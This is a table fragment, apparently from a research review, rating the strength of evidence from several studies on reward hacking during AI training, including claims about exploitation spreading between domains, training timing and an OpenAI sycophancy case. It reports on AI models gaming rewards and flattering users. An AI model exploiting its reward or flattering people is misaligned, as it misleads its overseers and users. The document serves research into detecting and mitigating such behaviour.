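| *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* | Exploitation spreads between domains | Weak | A policy designed to exploit rewards |
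| OpenAI, sycophancy | An added reward can raise exploitation | Weak | Several changes at once; timing unknown |
| Raychev and colleagues | More exposure raises exploitation | Moderate for exposure, none for timing | No checked prompts |
| *Which Loopholes Get Found?* | A late start may lower exploitation | Weak | Mathematics only; timing not tested |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Conservative early training may raise exploitation | Very weak | Three policies; the later penalty also changed |
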